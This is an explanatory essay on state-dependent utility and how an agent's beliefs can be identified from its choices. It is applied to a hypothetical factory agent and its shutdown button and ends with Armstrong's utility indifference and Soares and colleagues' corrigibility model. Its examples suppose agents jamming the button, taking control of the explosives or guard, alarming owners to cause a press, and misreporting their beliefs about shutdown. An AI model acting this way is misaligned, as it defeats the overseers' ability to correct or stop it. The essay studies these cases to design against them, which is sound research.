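The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze raised the problem in 1961, and Kenneth Arrow encountered it in the theory of insurance. A person buying cover against illness may want money more when ill, to pay for care, or less, because they can enjoy less. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility can move money between sickness and health at prices that would be fair if the risk of illness were 10%, and arranges to have twice as much when ill as when well. This choice fits a buyer who thinks the risk is 10% and values money twice as highly when ill, but it also fits one who values money equally in both states and thinks the risk is about 18%.

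In a 1974 paper on optimal insurance, Arrow accepted that nobody could separate beliefs from tastes by observing insurance purchases, and he took the probabilities as given. An insurer with good statistics on illness can do the same. Baccelli notes that this doesn't work for catastrophes, which are too rare to leave much data, so insurers have to consult experts. Shutdown is a similar case if the only estimate of its probability comes from the agent itself.

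Robert Aumann's 1963 theorem with Anscombe assumed state-independence, but he later objected to that assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), which was printed as an appendix to a paper by Drèze. Aumann's example was a man who loves his wife and would find life much less worth living without her. She is ill and must have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man may bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin. He thinks the two events are equally likely, but he bets on her survival, because if he won the coin bet there would be an even chance that his wife had died and he would have little use for the money.

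If $100 has a utility of 1 for him when she lives and 0.5 when she dies, the bet on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5, and the bet on the coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would infer that he thought her chance of survival was two thirds.

Savage replied later that month and admitted the difficulty was serious. He hoped to fit many decision problems into the framework of his theory, if necessary by bending common sense a little. He was willing to say, for example, that he wouldn't mind being hanged as long as it didn't harm his health or reputation. He could likewise imagine that the wife died in the medical sense and was then restored to her husband in good health.

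Savage needed such outcomes for his constant acts. The factory example would need "10 units while the agent is still running" in the state Press. A theorist can add such outcomes to the list, but an observer can't offer them in a real bet. Adding them also doesn't restore a unique probability, because the formula for v_s works for any list of outcomes, including imaginary ones.

Baccelli extends Aumann's example by making the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon who knows the procedure, so that his wife has good reason to want his honest forecast. A decision theorist tries to learn his forecast by offering him bets of up to $100. If his wife lives, x dollars are worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change the money's value to him.

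| Worth of x dollars if she dies | His probability of her death | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x (he becomes cautious) | 1/2 | The answer depends on the stake |
| −x (he renounces wealth) | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| The same for every x (nothing matters to him) | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| x/2 (he enjoys everything less) | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

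The first case violates P4 in the same way as the earlier example, where Press seemed more likely than No Press for a small prize and less likely for a large one. In the second case, if she dies, he would rather win nothing than a dollar, which violates P3. Baccelli shows that P4 still holds there, so neither postulate follows from the other.

An observer who checks the postulates will notice that something is wrong in the first two cases. In the last two, Mr Smith satisfies every postulate and the method gives a precise but false answer. An artificial agent that values units less after a shutdown would mislead its owners in the same way, and checking the postulates would not reveal the error.

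The statistician Herman Rubin stated the general conclusion in the title of a 1987 paper, *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (a "prior" is the set of probabilities one starts with). Rubin used weaker axioms than Savage's and did not assume state-independence. He found that a rational agent evaluates its options by adding up contributions from the different states, but that the axioms do not determine how to divide each contribution into a probability and a utility. Two statisticians who always make the same decisions from the same data may therefore describe themselves as having different priors, and no one can tell from their decisions which description is right.

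### Dollars and yen

One could object to the examples so far that the agent does value something equally in every state and the observer chose the wrong thing. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives an example in which two observers each make a reasonable choice and reach different probabilities.

An agent is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100 yen (state 1), 125 yen (state 2) or 150 yen (state 3) tomorrow. The agent has utility linear in money and is indifferent among three bets that each pay one dollar in a different state. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in every state infers that each state has a probability of 1/3.

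A second observer offers bets in yen. In state 1, 100 yen buys a dollar, while in state 3 a dollar costs 150 yen. Since the agent is indifferent among the dollar bets, it is also indifferent among a bet that pays 100 yen in state 1, one that pays 125 yen in state 2 and one that pays 150 yen in state 3. If a yen is worth the same in every state, then

100 × q(1) = 125 × q(2) = 150 × q(3).

The only probabilities that satisfy this and add up to 1 are 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

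The rescaling formula connects the two answers. Suppose a dollar has a utility of 1 in every state under the first observer's representation. A yen then has a utility of 1/100, 1/125 or 1/150, depending on the state. Multiplying each of these by 1/3 and dividing by the matching yen probability gives a yen a utility of about 0.0082 in all three states. On this second scale, a dollar has a utility of 0.82 in state 1, 1.03 in state 2 and 1.23 in state 3. Each observer's utility function therefore gives one currency the same utility in every state, while the utility of the other varies.

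If the observers put both currencies on a single list of outcomes, the agent violates P3, because it prefers 120 yen to a dollar in state 1 but prefers the dollar in state 3. Savage's theorem then gives no probability until someone removes one currency from the list, and the postulates don't determine which one. His uniqueness result therefore holds only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant.

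An agent that buys imported food and pays local rent has no obvious reason to treat either currency as the constant one. Even if both observers agree to measure payoffs in a basket of goods instead of money, the agent may enjoy the basket more in some states than in others, and rescaling applies again.

### Small worlds

Savage had already seen part of this difficulty in 1954. He called a complete description of everything that matters to a person the *grand world*. Nobody can reason about the grand world directly, so people use *small worlds*, which ignore most distinctions. In one of Savage's examples, Jones must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. He may treat these as three certain pleasures, even though the convertible will be worth having only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and what the thousand dollars will do for him is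 just as uncertain. An outcome in a small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain consequences.

For this reason, a small world can satisfy all the postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose the factory agent ultimately cares about the money its units earn. The owners tend to press the button when demand is weak, so a unit sells for an average of $2 if nobody presses the button and $1 if somebody does. In the grand world, the agent's probability for Press is 0.2. An observer who takes units as the outcomes finds that each unit adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to an act's value in No Press and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in Press. Dividing 0.2 by the total of 1.8 gives a probability of about 0.11 for Press, whereas taking dollars as the outcomes gives 0.2.

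Savage showed that the two levels agree exactly when the average advantage of one small-world outcome over another, measured in grand-world utility, is the same in every small-world state. He called a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*, and one whose probabilities also match the grand world's a *real microcosm*. He thought people would rarely mistake one for the other, but admitted he couldn't find a practical test to tell them apart.

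The exchange-rate example makes his optimism hard to share, since dollars and yen are both everyday outcomes and at most one of them can give the grand-world probabilities. The grand world's own probabilities are also unique only if we assume that each grand-world outcome is worth the same in every grand-world state, so even an observer who had access to the grand world would have to adopt that convention.

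### Beliefs that vary with the act

So far every alternative representation has used one probability function for all acts. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli shows that preferences satisfying Savage's postulates can also be represented with probabilities that depend on the act, as long as other changes in the representation offset the differences in probability.

Suppose the factory agent values x units at √x in both states, which would normally make it cautious. Suppose it also thinks its choices influence the button, so that No Press has a probability of 0.894 if it does act A. Act A is then worth 0.894 × √10, or about 2.83, which is the square root of 8. Act B yields 6 units whatever happens, so it is worth √6, or about 2.45.

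One can do this for every act. If an act yields x units in No Press and y in Press, some probability of Press makes the act's value equal to the square root of 0.8x + 0.2y. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the acts, so this agent makes the same choices as one that values units at face value and gives Press a probability of 0.2. The first agent's optimism about each act cancels out its caution. It gives Press a probability of 0.106 when it bets 10 units against a press and 0.447 when it bets 10 units on one.

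An observer who sees only such bets therefore can't tell whether an agent believes it can influence the button. The representation theorems assume that states are act-independent, but the fact that an agent obeys the axioms is no evidence that it believes this assumption.

### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division into states, acts and outcomes altogether. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), all three are propositions, such as "the agent does act A", "someone presses the button" and "the factory makes 10 units". The agent has a probability P(X) for each proposition X and a *desirability* V(X), which measures how welcome the news that X is true would be. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is a weighted average:

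V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of an act is likewise the average desirability of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities given that act. Jamming the button makes a press less probable, and this calculation accounts for the change without redescribing the states. Jeffrey also does not need state-independence, because "10 units and a press" and "10 units and no press" are different propositions and may have different desirabilities.

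The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. Besides order and continuity, the axioms require that "X or Y" always ranks between X and Y when the two are incompatible and the agent ranks one above the other. A further condition, *impartiality*, concerns probability. Suppose the agent ranks X and Y equally, and combining either of them with some less desirable Z, incompatible with both, gives equally ranked results. Adding X to Z then raises its desirability as much as adding Y does, which suggests X and Y are equally probable. Impartiality requires that X and Y also have equal effects on any other proposition in Z's place.

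These axioms don't determine a unique probability function. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every X the agent considers, and cV + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certainly true. The first condition ensures that V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V. The new pair also obeys the averaging rule. P and the product P × V both add up over incompatible propositions, so P′ and P′ × V′, which are weighted sums of those two, add up in the same way.

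Suppose the factory agent has committed itself to act A and measures desirability relative to its average of 8 units. Press then has a desirability of −8, No Press has one of 2, and a proposition that is certainly true has one of 0. Let a and d be 1 and b be 0. If c is 0.05, the probability of Press becomes 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12. If c is −0.05, it becomes 0.2 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.28. Both values of c are allowed if every proposition the agent considers has a desirability between −20 and 20. The agent ranks propositions the same way whether the probability of Press is 0.2, 0.12 or 0.28.

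Changing c can even change which of two propositions is more probable. Suppose the agent has no stake in the tosses of a fair coin. The proposition that two tosses both land heads then has a desirability of 0, and its probability is 0.25 for every value of c. Press is less likely than two heads when its probability is 0.2 and more likely when it is 0.28.

This leaves less freedom than Savage's framework, where q can be any function that is positive in the right states. In Jeffrey's, the single number c determines every change in probability, and equally desirable propositions keep the same ratio of probabilities. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probability function is unique. But an agent whose output can only range from 0 to 10 units has limited desirabilities.

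Jeffrey's framework also treats the null case differently. Suppose that every outcome after a press is equally desirable. The probability of Press still affects how much desirability changes when Press is combined with another proposition, unless the two propositions are equally desirable. Preferences can therefore distinguish an agent that is indifferent among the outcomes after a press from one that thinks a press is impossible.

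The distinction depends on the agent ranking Press itself against other propositions, which none of Savage's bets require it to do. Baccelli places Jeffrey in an introspective tradition, in which an observer need not be able to infer preferences from choices. The factory's owners could ask their agent whether it would welcome news of a press, but they could learn the answer from its behaviour only by letting the agent affect whether the press happens.

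## Since 1981: what further evidence can recover a unique probability

In its bets, the factory agent weighs a unit in No Press four times as heavily as a unit in Press. This fits a probability of 0.2 for Press if units are worth the same in both states. But the agent would make the same bets if it gave Press a probability of 1/3 and cared twice as much about a unit in No Press, because 2/3 × 2 is four times 1/3 × 1.

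An observer needs other evidence to find the 1/3. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) surveys the attempts to supply it and notes that they all rely on the agent revising its beliefs at some point. They differ in what prompts the revision: a hypothetical question, the agent's own action or some news.

### Lotteries over states and prizes

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler used the agent's ranking of *state-prize lotteries* in addition to its ranking of acts. A state-prize lottery fixes the chance of each combination of state and prize. For example, one lottery gives a 50% chance of a press with 10 units and a 50% chance of no press with nothing. The lottery stipulates the probability of a press, which the agent has to judge for itself when it ranks acts.

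If the second ranking obeys order, independence and continuity, it yields a utility u(x, s) for each prize x in each state s. These utilities share one scale across both states. The ranking of acts yields the functions w_s of the additive representation. A *consistency axiom* links the two rankings: if two lotteries differ only in what they yield after a press, the agent must rank them as it ranks the corresponding acts. It follows that, in each state that isn't null,

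w_s(x) = c(s) × u(x, s) + d(s),

and the probability of a state is its c(s) divided by the sum of the c's.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- an even chance of a press with 10 units or no press with nothing;
- an even chance of a press with nothing or no press with 5 units.

Both lotteries set the probability of a press at one half, so the agent's own forecast doesn't affect its choice between them. If its utility is linear in units, a unit in No Press must be worth two in Press. Its bets weigh No Press against Press four to one. Dividing each weight by the value of a unit in that state gives c = 4/2 = 2 for No Press and 1/1 = 1 for Press, so the probability of Press is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3.

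The theory also requires the agent to compare lotteries that give a state different probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler's example is a football fan who must rank watching a game in the stadium in the rain against watching it at home while the sun shines. They admitted that it is hard to imagine anyone actually facing this choice, but argued that people make related choices whenever they influence an event, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. They added that critics had made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts. Tsakas objects that such methods are cumbersome to use because an observer would need the agent's hypothetical choices.

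The factory's owners could make the lotteries real by letting a roulette wheel decide whether to press the button. But the agent may not value a press decided by the wheel the same as one decided by the owners. For example, an agent that takes the owners' decision to press as a sign that the units are faulty would learn nothing about the units from a press decided by the wheel. The utilities the owners measure with the wheel might then be wrong for the presses they care about.

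State-prize lotteries can also help explain why a state is null. Suppose the agent is indifferent between all acts given Press. If it prefers "a press with 10 units" to "a press with nothing", it cares about what follows a press, so it must be indifferent between the acts because it thinks a press impossible. If it is indifferent between those too, even this larger set of preferences can't reveal how likely it thinks a press is. Karni and Schmeidler's later restatement, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), makes explicit that the probability is unique only conditional on the states in which the agent prefers some prizes to others.

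In 1973, Peter Fishburn proposed comparing acts conditional on different events. His theory rules out cases where every outcome given one event is better than every outcome given another. Karni and Schmeidler rejected this restriction because life insurance violates it. An agent that prefers any outcome without a shutdown to any outcome with one would also violate it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the dollar and yen example, also proved a theorem of this kind in 1990. They let the agent compare lotteries that it would receive in different states. These comparisons put the utilities for all the states on one scale, and the agent's bets then determine the probabilities. In their example, the observers would have to ask whether an extra dollar matters as much to the agent when it buys 100 yen as when it buys 150. If it does, the dollar observer's probabilities of 1/3 are right.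 If it matters one and a half times as much when it buys 150 yen, the yen observer's probabilities are right. The factory's owners would have to ask how many units after a press are worth one unit without a press, and they would face the same difficulty in making the choice real.

### A hypothetical probability

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) took a less demanding approach that uses preferences under only one supposed set of probabilities. The agent ranks acts as usual, then ranks them again supposing that the states have given probabilities. A consistency axiom links the two rankings.

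The owners might ask the agent how it would bet if there were an even chance that they press the button. If it would then exchange two units in Press for one in No Press, a unit in No Press is worth twice as much to it as a unit in Press. Its actual rate is four to one, so its odds against a press must be two to one, which again gives a probability of 1/3 for a press.

The weakness is that the result can depend on which probability the owners suppose. An agent might ignore the supposition and report its ordinary four-to-one rate. If the owners supposed a probability of 0.5, they would infer that a unit in No Press is worth four in Press, and calculate that the agent's actual probability for a press is 0.5. If they supposed 0.1, they would calculate 0.1. Checking for consistency within each state wouldn't expose the mistake, because the agent ranks outcomes within each state the same way in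 both rankings. State-prize lotteries would expose it, because the axioms require one utility function to fit the agent's answers at every supposed probability.

Karni and the philosopher Philippe Mongin compared the two systems in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000). They concluded that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and does not guarantee a unique result, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system guarantees one. Even when an agent's preferences over acts satisfy state-independence, Anscombe and Aumann's method and the state-prize lotteries can give different probabilities, as they do here with 0.2 and 1/3. Karni and Mongin argued that in such cases the state-prize figure is the one that represents the agent's beliefs. If they are right, an agent can pass every test of state-independence and still have utilities that depend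 on the state.

### Choices that change the chance of a press

Drèze relied on actual choices in which the agent influences the state. He began this work in his 1958 doctoral dissertation and published the complete theory in 1987.

Suppose the factory agent can send its owners a reassuring report, which cuts the probability of a press from 0.2 to 0.1. Sending it lowers the agent's utility by 1 whether or not they press. Let N be the agent's expected utility if nobody presses the button and R its expected utility if somebody does. Without the report it expects 0.8N + 0.2R, and with the report it expects 0.9N + 0.1R − 1. If it sends the report, then

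0.1 × (N − R) ≥ 1,

so No Press must be worth at least 10 more to it than Press. During act A the difference is exactly 10, and the agent is only just willing to pay. During act B the difference is zero, and it would not pay.

Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome in Press wouldn't change the agent's choices among ordinary bets, so those choices can't reveal this difference. But Press would then be worth 90 more than No Press during act A, and the agent would sacrifice up to 9 units of utility to raise the probability of a press by 0.1. Choices among unriggable bets leave the constants b_s arbitrary, but once the agent can affect the state, only a constant that is the same in both states remains arbitrary. Utility indifference changes exactly these constants, and an agent that expects the same utility from Press and No Press would give up nothing to change the probability of a press.

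The calculation took the probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 as known. If they are unknown, the payment reveals only the change in probability multiplied by the difference in utility, and only if the report has no other attraction for the agent. In a later paper, Drèze showed how to obtain the probabilities themselves by comparing gambles over actions and bets. Let the bonus be 2 extra units in Press or 1 extra unit in No Press, and offer the agent two coin tosses:

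| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Report and bonus | Neither |
| Apart | Report only | Bonus only |

Each toss gives an even chance of the report and an even chance of the bonus, so the disutility of the report and the agent's attitude to a press cancel out. The agent is indifferent only if the bonus is worth the same with the report as without it. Since the report changes the chance of a press, this requires 2 units in Press to be worth as much as 1 in No Press. Together with the four-to-one bets, this gives a probability of 1/3 for Press when the agent sends no report.

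With more states, the agent needs more ways to change their probabilities. Drèze's example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking a crew makes dismasting less likely if there is a storm but doesn't affect the weather. Tomorrow's forecast changes the probability of a storm. Neither is enough on its own, but choices that involve both the crew and the forecast can identify all three probabilities. In general, the available actions and news must produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

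Drèze concedes that many situations won't meet this condition. His method also assumes that an action doesn't change how the agent values outcomes within each state. Tsakas adds that nobody can influence a fact that is already settled, so actions can't reveal beliefs about such facts. Some theorists have held that we can identify an agent's beliefs about an event only if the agent can influence that event. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that a solution is possible even when the agent has no influence.

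For shutdown, the owners need to know whether the agent would give something up to make a button press less likely. They can ask the agent, but to observe a real choice they must give it some influence over the button or convince it that it has some.

### Detecting a false report

Researchers who want forecasts usually pay people according to the accuracy of their reports. Many use a *binarized scoring rule*, which gives a more accurate report a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. This rewards honesty only if the prize is worth the same to the person in every state. Our factory agent would report a probability of 0.2 for Press under such a rule, because it maximises its chance of winning weighted by how much it values the prize in each state.

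Two 1999 papers, one by Karni and one by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray, assumed that utility is bounded and approximated the true belief by using ever larger prizes. This method requires enormous or hypothetical payments. Tsakas's *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) uses one more choice, made after the agent reports its belief, to show only whether the report is too high, too low or accurate.

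The extra choice uses an *influential action*, which everyone knows will make the event more likely, though nobody needs to know by how much. In Tsakas's main example, the experimenter wants to know how likely a voter thinks a Democratic victory is, and can donate to the Democratic campaign. The voter chooses between two coin tosses. The first yields either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the second yields exactly one of them. A voter who prefers the first toss values the prize more if the Democrat wins, and has therefore reported too high a probability of victory. A voter who prefers the second has reported too low a probability, and one who is indifferent has reported accurately.

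These are the same two tosses as in Drèze's test, but the experimenter now controls the action. In the factory, suppose the owners could use an extra inspection that would raise the agent's probability of a press from 1/3 to 1/2. A prize of 10 units is worth 10 × (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1), or about 16.7, without the inspection and 10 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) = 15 with it. The agent therefore prefers to get the prize and the inspection separately, and the owners learn that its reported 0.2 was too low. They can ask this question without giving the agent control over the button, provided it believes that they will carry out the inspection and deliver the units even after a press.

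### Identification by proxy

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) recovers the exact probability, and the 2023 paper gives the axioms. The method adds a second uncertain event, the *proxy*. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once it knows which state has occurred.

Tsakas adapts Aumann's example of the sick wife. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover, and money would be worth more to her if he did. He joins a trial in which he is equally likely to receive a new drug or a placebo. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but if he does, it makes no difference to her which treatment he had. Bets on the treatment that pay only if he recovers therefore reveal her probability that he received the drug, given recovery. Bets that pay only if he stays paralysed reveal her probability that he received the drug, given that he stays paralysed.

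Suppose these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.40. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, then

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50,

so r is 0.25. This includes the possible benefit of the drug, whereas the observer wants to know what she would believe without the trial. The joint probabilities follow:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

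A placebo leaves her original belief unchanged, so that belief is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The observer can then also learn about her utilities. In one version of the example, the terms at which she is indifferent about buying insurance would imply a 90% chance of recovery if money were worth the same to her in both states. Since she actually believes the chance is 10%, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

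The method needs four conditions:

- The agent has no stake in the proxy once it knows the state.
- Some outcome of the proxy leaves its original belief unchanged.
- It accepts the announced probability of the proxy.
- Its beliefs about the proxy differ enough from state to state. With two states, this means only that the proxy and the state are not independent.

An observer can test the last condition with bets if the first one holds. Choices may refute some of the others but can't confirm them. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable they have chosen. The method is also difficult to apply in practice, because people make mistakes in updating their beliefs and find conditional bets confusing.

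In the factory, the owners could secretly toss a fair coin to choose between the usual manager and a stricter one, and tell the agent about the toss but not its result. If the agent gives the stricter manager a probability of 2/3 given a press and 1/3 given no press, its overall probability for a press is 1/2. Its probability for a press under the usual manager is then (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2) = 1/3, which could not be determined from the ordinary bets.

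This doesn't require the agent to have any influence over the button, but the owners must be able to reward it after a press with something it still values. If it values nothing after shutdown, it will be indifferent between all bets whose rewards come only after a press, and the calculation can't begin. Tsakas excludes this case by assuming that no state is null. The first condition could also fail if the agent expects the stricter manager to interfere with it later, since it would then care who was on duty even when nobody pressed the button.

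The same principle applies to news. Tsakas suggests using a prediction that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. The charlatan's prediction would not change the agent's mind. In 2019, the economist Jay Lu proposed a related method based on how often an agent makes each choice under different kinds of information. Tsakas considers it promising but notes that it may need a lot of data.

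### Whether there is a belief to find

All these methods assume that one of the probabilities that fit the agent's bets is the right one. Behaviourists deny this because they hold that preferences are the basic facts and a probability is only a way of describing them, a view philosophers also call constructivism. On this view, if two representations predict the same choices, neither is more correct than the other.

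The behaviourist can even explain learning without a unique starting probability. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, pointed out that if two representations of the same preferences are updated on the same news, they give different probabilities but still agree on preferences. Suppose the factory agent hears a rumour that is twice as likely if a press is coming. A representation that began at 0.2 moves to 1/3, and one that began at 0.5 moves to 2/3. The first values a unit equally in both states and the second values a unit four times as highly in No Press, so both now give a unit in No Press twice the weight of a unit in Press.

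Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting bets. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own investments, and does not care whether the expert will buy a house. The factory's owners are in the same position if they want to plan production using their agent's forecast of a press.

Karni and Schmeidler's 1991 paper also describes a way to choose a unique probability by convention. Economists often need a single probability to state their results, and they can get one by choosing a scale for the utilities. Kenneth Arrow had shown that a cautious investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. To preserve this result when utility depends on the state, Karni and Schmeidler set the value of the first small gain at 1 in every state. They said that the resulting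 probability need not represent what the investor believes, and it can change when the investor's wealth changes.

Different conventions can also give different probabilities. Suppose the factory agent can earn from 0 to 10 units and its bets weight No Press over Press by four to one, but it has no use for more than 5 units after a press. Setting the value of the first unit at 1 in both states gives Press a probability of 0.2. Karni and Schmeidler mention another convention, which sets the worst outcome in each state at 0 and the best at 1. Contributions range from 0 to 40 in No Press and from 0 to 5 in Press, so this convention gives Press a probability of 5/45, or about 0.11. Such a convention may be useful for stating a theorem, but the owners can't use it to learn what their agent expects.

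A realist holds that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Tsakas takes this position, but notes that a behaviourist could keep the mathematics and define the agent's belief as the probability that the proxy method yields. The philosopher Edward Elliott examines what realism requires in a draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. He treats multiplying every probability by ten as only a change of scale, like measuring a length in inches instead of metres. He also accepts more elaborate changes if each old number corresponds to exactly one new number and the rule for combining beliefs with utilities changes to match. Rescaling probabilities against state-dependent utilities fails this test because it can give different probabilities to two events that the agent considered equally likely. For a realist, the rescaled version therefore describes an agent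 with different beliefs.

Realists can still disagree about whether choices alone are enough to discover an agent's beliefs. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that extend beyond choices. State-prize lotteries support this view when nobody can carry them out. The proxy method uses only choices, but it depends on assumptions that choices can't confirm.

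An artificial agent may offer evidence that a person does not, because its designer may be able to change its utilities directly. According to Elliott, a realist reading of expected utility theory treats beliefs and utilities as separate causes of preference, so either could be combined with a different version of the other. Suppose one program stores a probability of 0.2 for Press and values units equally in both states, while another stores 0.5 and values a unit at 0.4 in Press and 1.6 in No Press. They make the same bets, and both choose act A over act B. If the designer sets the value of a unit to 1 in both states, the first program still chooses A, but the second switches to B, because A is now worth 5 to it and B is worth 6.

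## 2010 to 2015: compensating an agent so that shutdown makes no difference to it

A designer who can set an agent's utilities directly can also try to make the agent indifferent to its own shutdown. Armstrong (2010) worked out a way to do this in *Utility indifference*. He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard who will blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the guard before it did anything suspicious. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because taking control of them would add steps to its plan that could fail.

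Others had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objected that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that nobody can predict what a very intelligent system would do with a false belief. He therefore proposed changing the AI's values instead of its beliefs.

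### A correction for each history

In Armstrong's set-up, the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire. Somewhere on the wire, a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it, and the designer makes blocking extremely unlikely. The designer then has to define only this event for the AI.

Call a complete course of events, from beginning to end, a *world*. Put all the worlds that share the same history up to the random event into one group, E. Within the group, E1 contains the worlds in which the signal gets through, and E0 contains those in which the wire blocks it. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utilities of the worlds in E1 and E0, weighted by probability. Armstrong keeps the original utility u for every world in E0 and gives every world in E1 the new utility

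v(world) = u(world) + U(E0) − U(E1).

The two averages are now equal:

average of v over E0 = U(E0)

average of v over E1 = U(E1) + U(E0) − U(E1) = U(E0).

Suppose the factory agent is doing act A and the owners have pressed the button. If the wire blocks the signal, the agent finishes the run and makes 10 units. If the signal gets through, the agent is equally likely to salvage 2 units or none, an average of 1. The correction is 10 − 1 = 9, which makes the two shutdown worlds worth 11 and 9. The agent still prefers salvaging 2 units to salvaging none, but it is now indifferent to whether the signal gets through.

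A participant in a 2010 online discussion of the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, showed why each history needs its own correction. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a backup copy. It values being blown up without a backup at 0 and every other outcome at 2. An explosion is then worth 1 on average and survival 2, so a single correction would add 1 to every explosion outcome. If the AI then learned that it had no backup, an explosion would be worth 1 and survival 2, and it would want to disarm the explosives. Separate corrections add 2 if there is no backup and nothing if there is one, so the AI stays indifferent whichever it learns.

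Armstrong proved this in general. The worlds in a group are indistinguishable until the random event happens, so any earlier evidence rules out either all of them or none.

This is one reason Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed whatever the agent finds out. His other reason was to avoid dividing by zero. U(E0) is the sum of the utilities of the worlds in E0, each multiplied by its probability, divided by the total probability of E0. If the AI works out beforehand that the wire can't block the signal, both the sum and the total probability are zero. The correction for the worlds that can still happen then depends on 0/0, and the program may fail. For a similar reason, he advised against setting the chance of blocking to exactly zero, even though a zero chance would make shutdown certain. He thought a coin toss in chaotic surroundings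 might do if a quantum event was not available.

The designer needs access to the AI's utility function but doesn't have to understand it. Some participants in the 2010 discussion thought this made the method useless. They argued that if you can read the utility function, you can check whether it ranks good outcomes above bad ones, and if you can't read it, you can't correct it. The reply was that knowing a function is very different from knowing what a powerful system would do to maximise it. This answers the first half of the objection, but as another participant pointed out, it doesn't help with a system that has no separate utility function to correct.

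### A model with three steps

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, studied the idea in a simpler model. First, the agent takes an action a1, which can affect the probability that the programmers press the button. Then the programmers either press it or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, such as shutting down or carrying on. The agent chooses a2 to maximise its utility given what has happened, and it chooses a1 knowing that it will choose a2 in this way.

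The programmers have two utility functions. The *normal utility* U_N is their first attempt to describe what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The *shutdown utility* U_S rewards a proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine them into one function U that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
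3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent maximise U_N.

The simplest attempt uses U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. The factory agent, as shown earlier, jams the button if c is below 5. The proof that Soares and colleagues gave for the general case includes a formula for this threshold. Let N be the agent's normal utility if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and let q be the probability of No Press in that case. Suppose that interfering lowers normal utility by k and changes the probability of a press by d. The agent will then pay to make a press less likely if

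c < N − k − qk/d,

and, by the same reasoning, it will pay to make a press more likely if

c > N − k + qk/d.

Jamming lowers utility by 1 and removes a 0.2 chance of a press, so the first threshold is 9 − 0.8/0.2 = 5. Suppose the agent can also alarm its owners, which lowers normal utility by 1 and raises the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.6. The second threshold is then 9 + 0.8/0.4 = 11.

A reward of 10 is safe against both actions. But if a better order makes the run worth 20, the first threshold rises to 19 − 4 = 15 and the reward is too small. If the customer cuts the order and the run is worth only 4, the second threshold falls to 3 + 2 = 5, so the reward is too large and the agent alarms its owners. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that wins the lottery after its designers have fixed the reward.

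This result applies to more than shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the work of Soares and colleagues, explains it with a gambler who faces a large prize and a small one. The gambler will accept a slightly smaller prize if his odds of winning the large one improve enough. He stops making such trades only when the two prizes are equal.

### The compensation term

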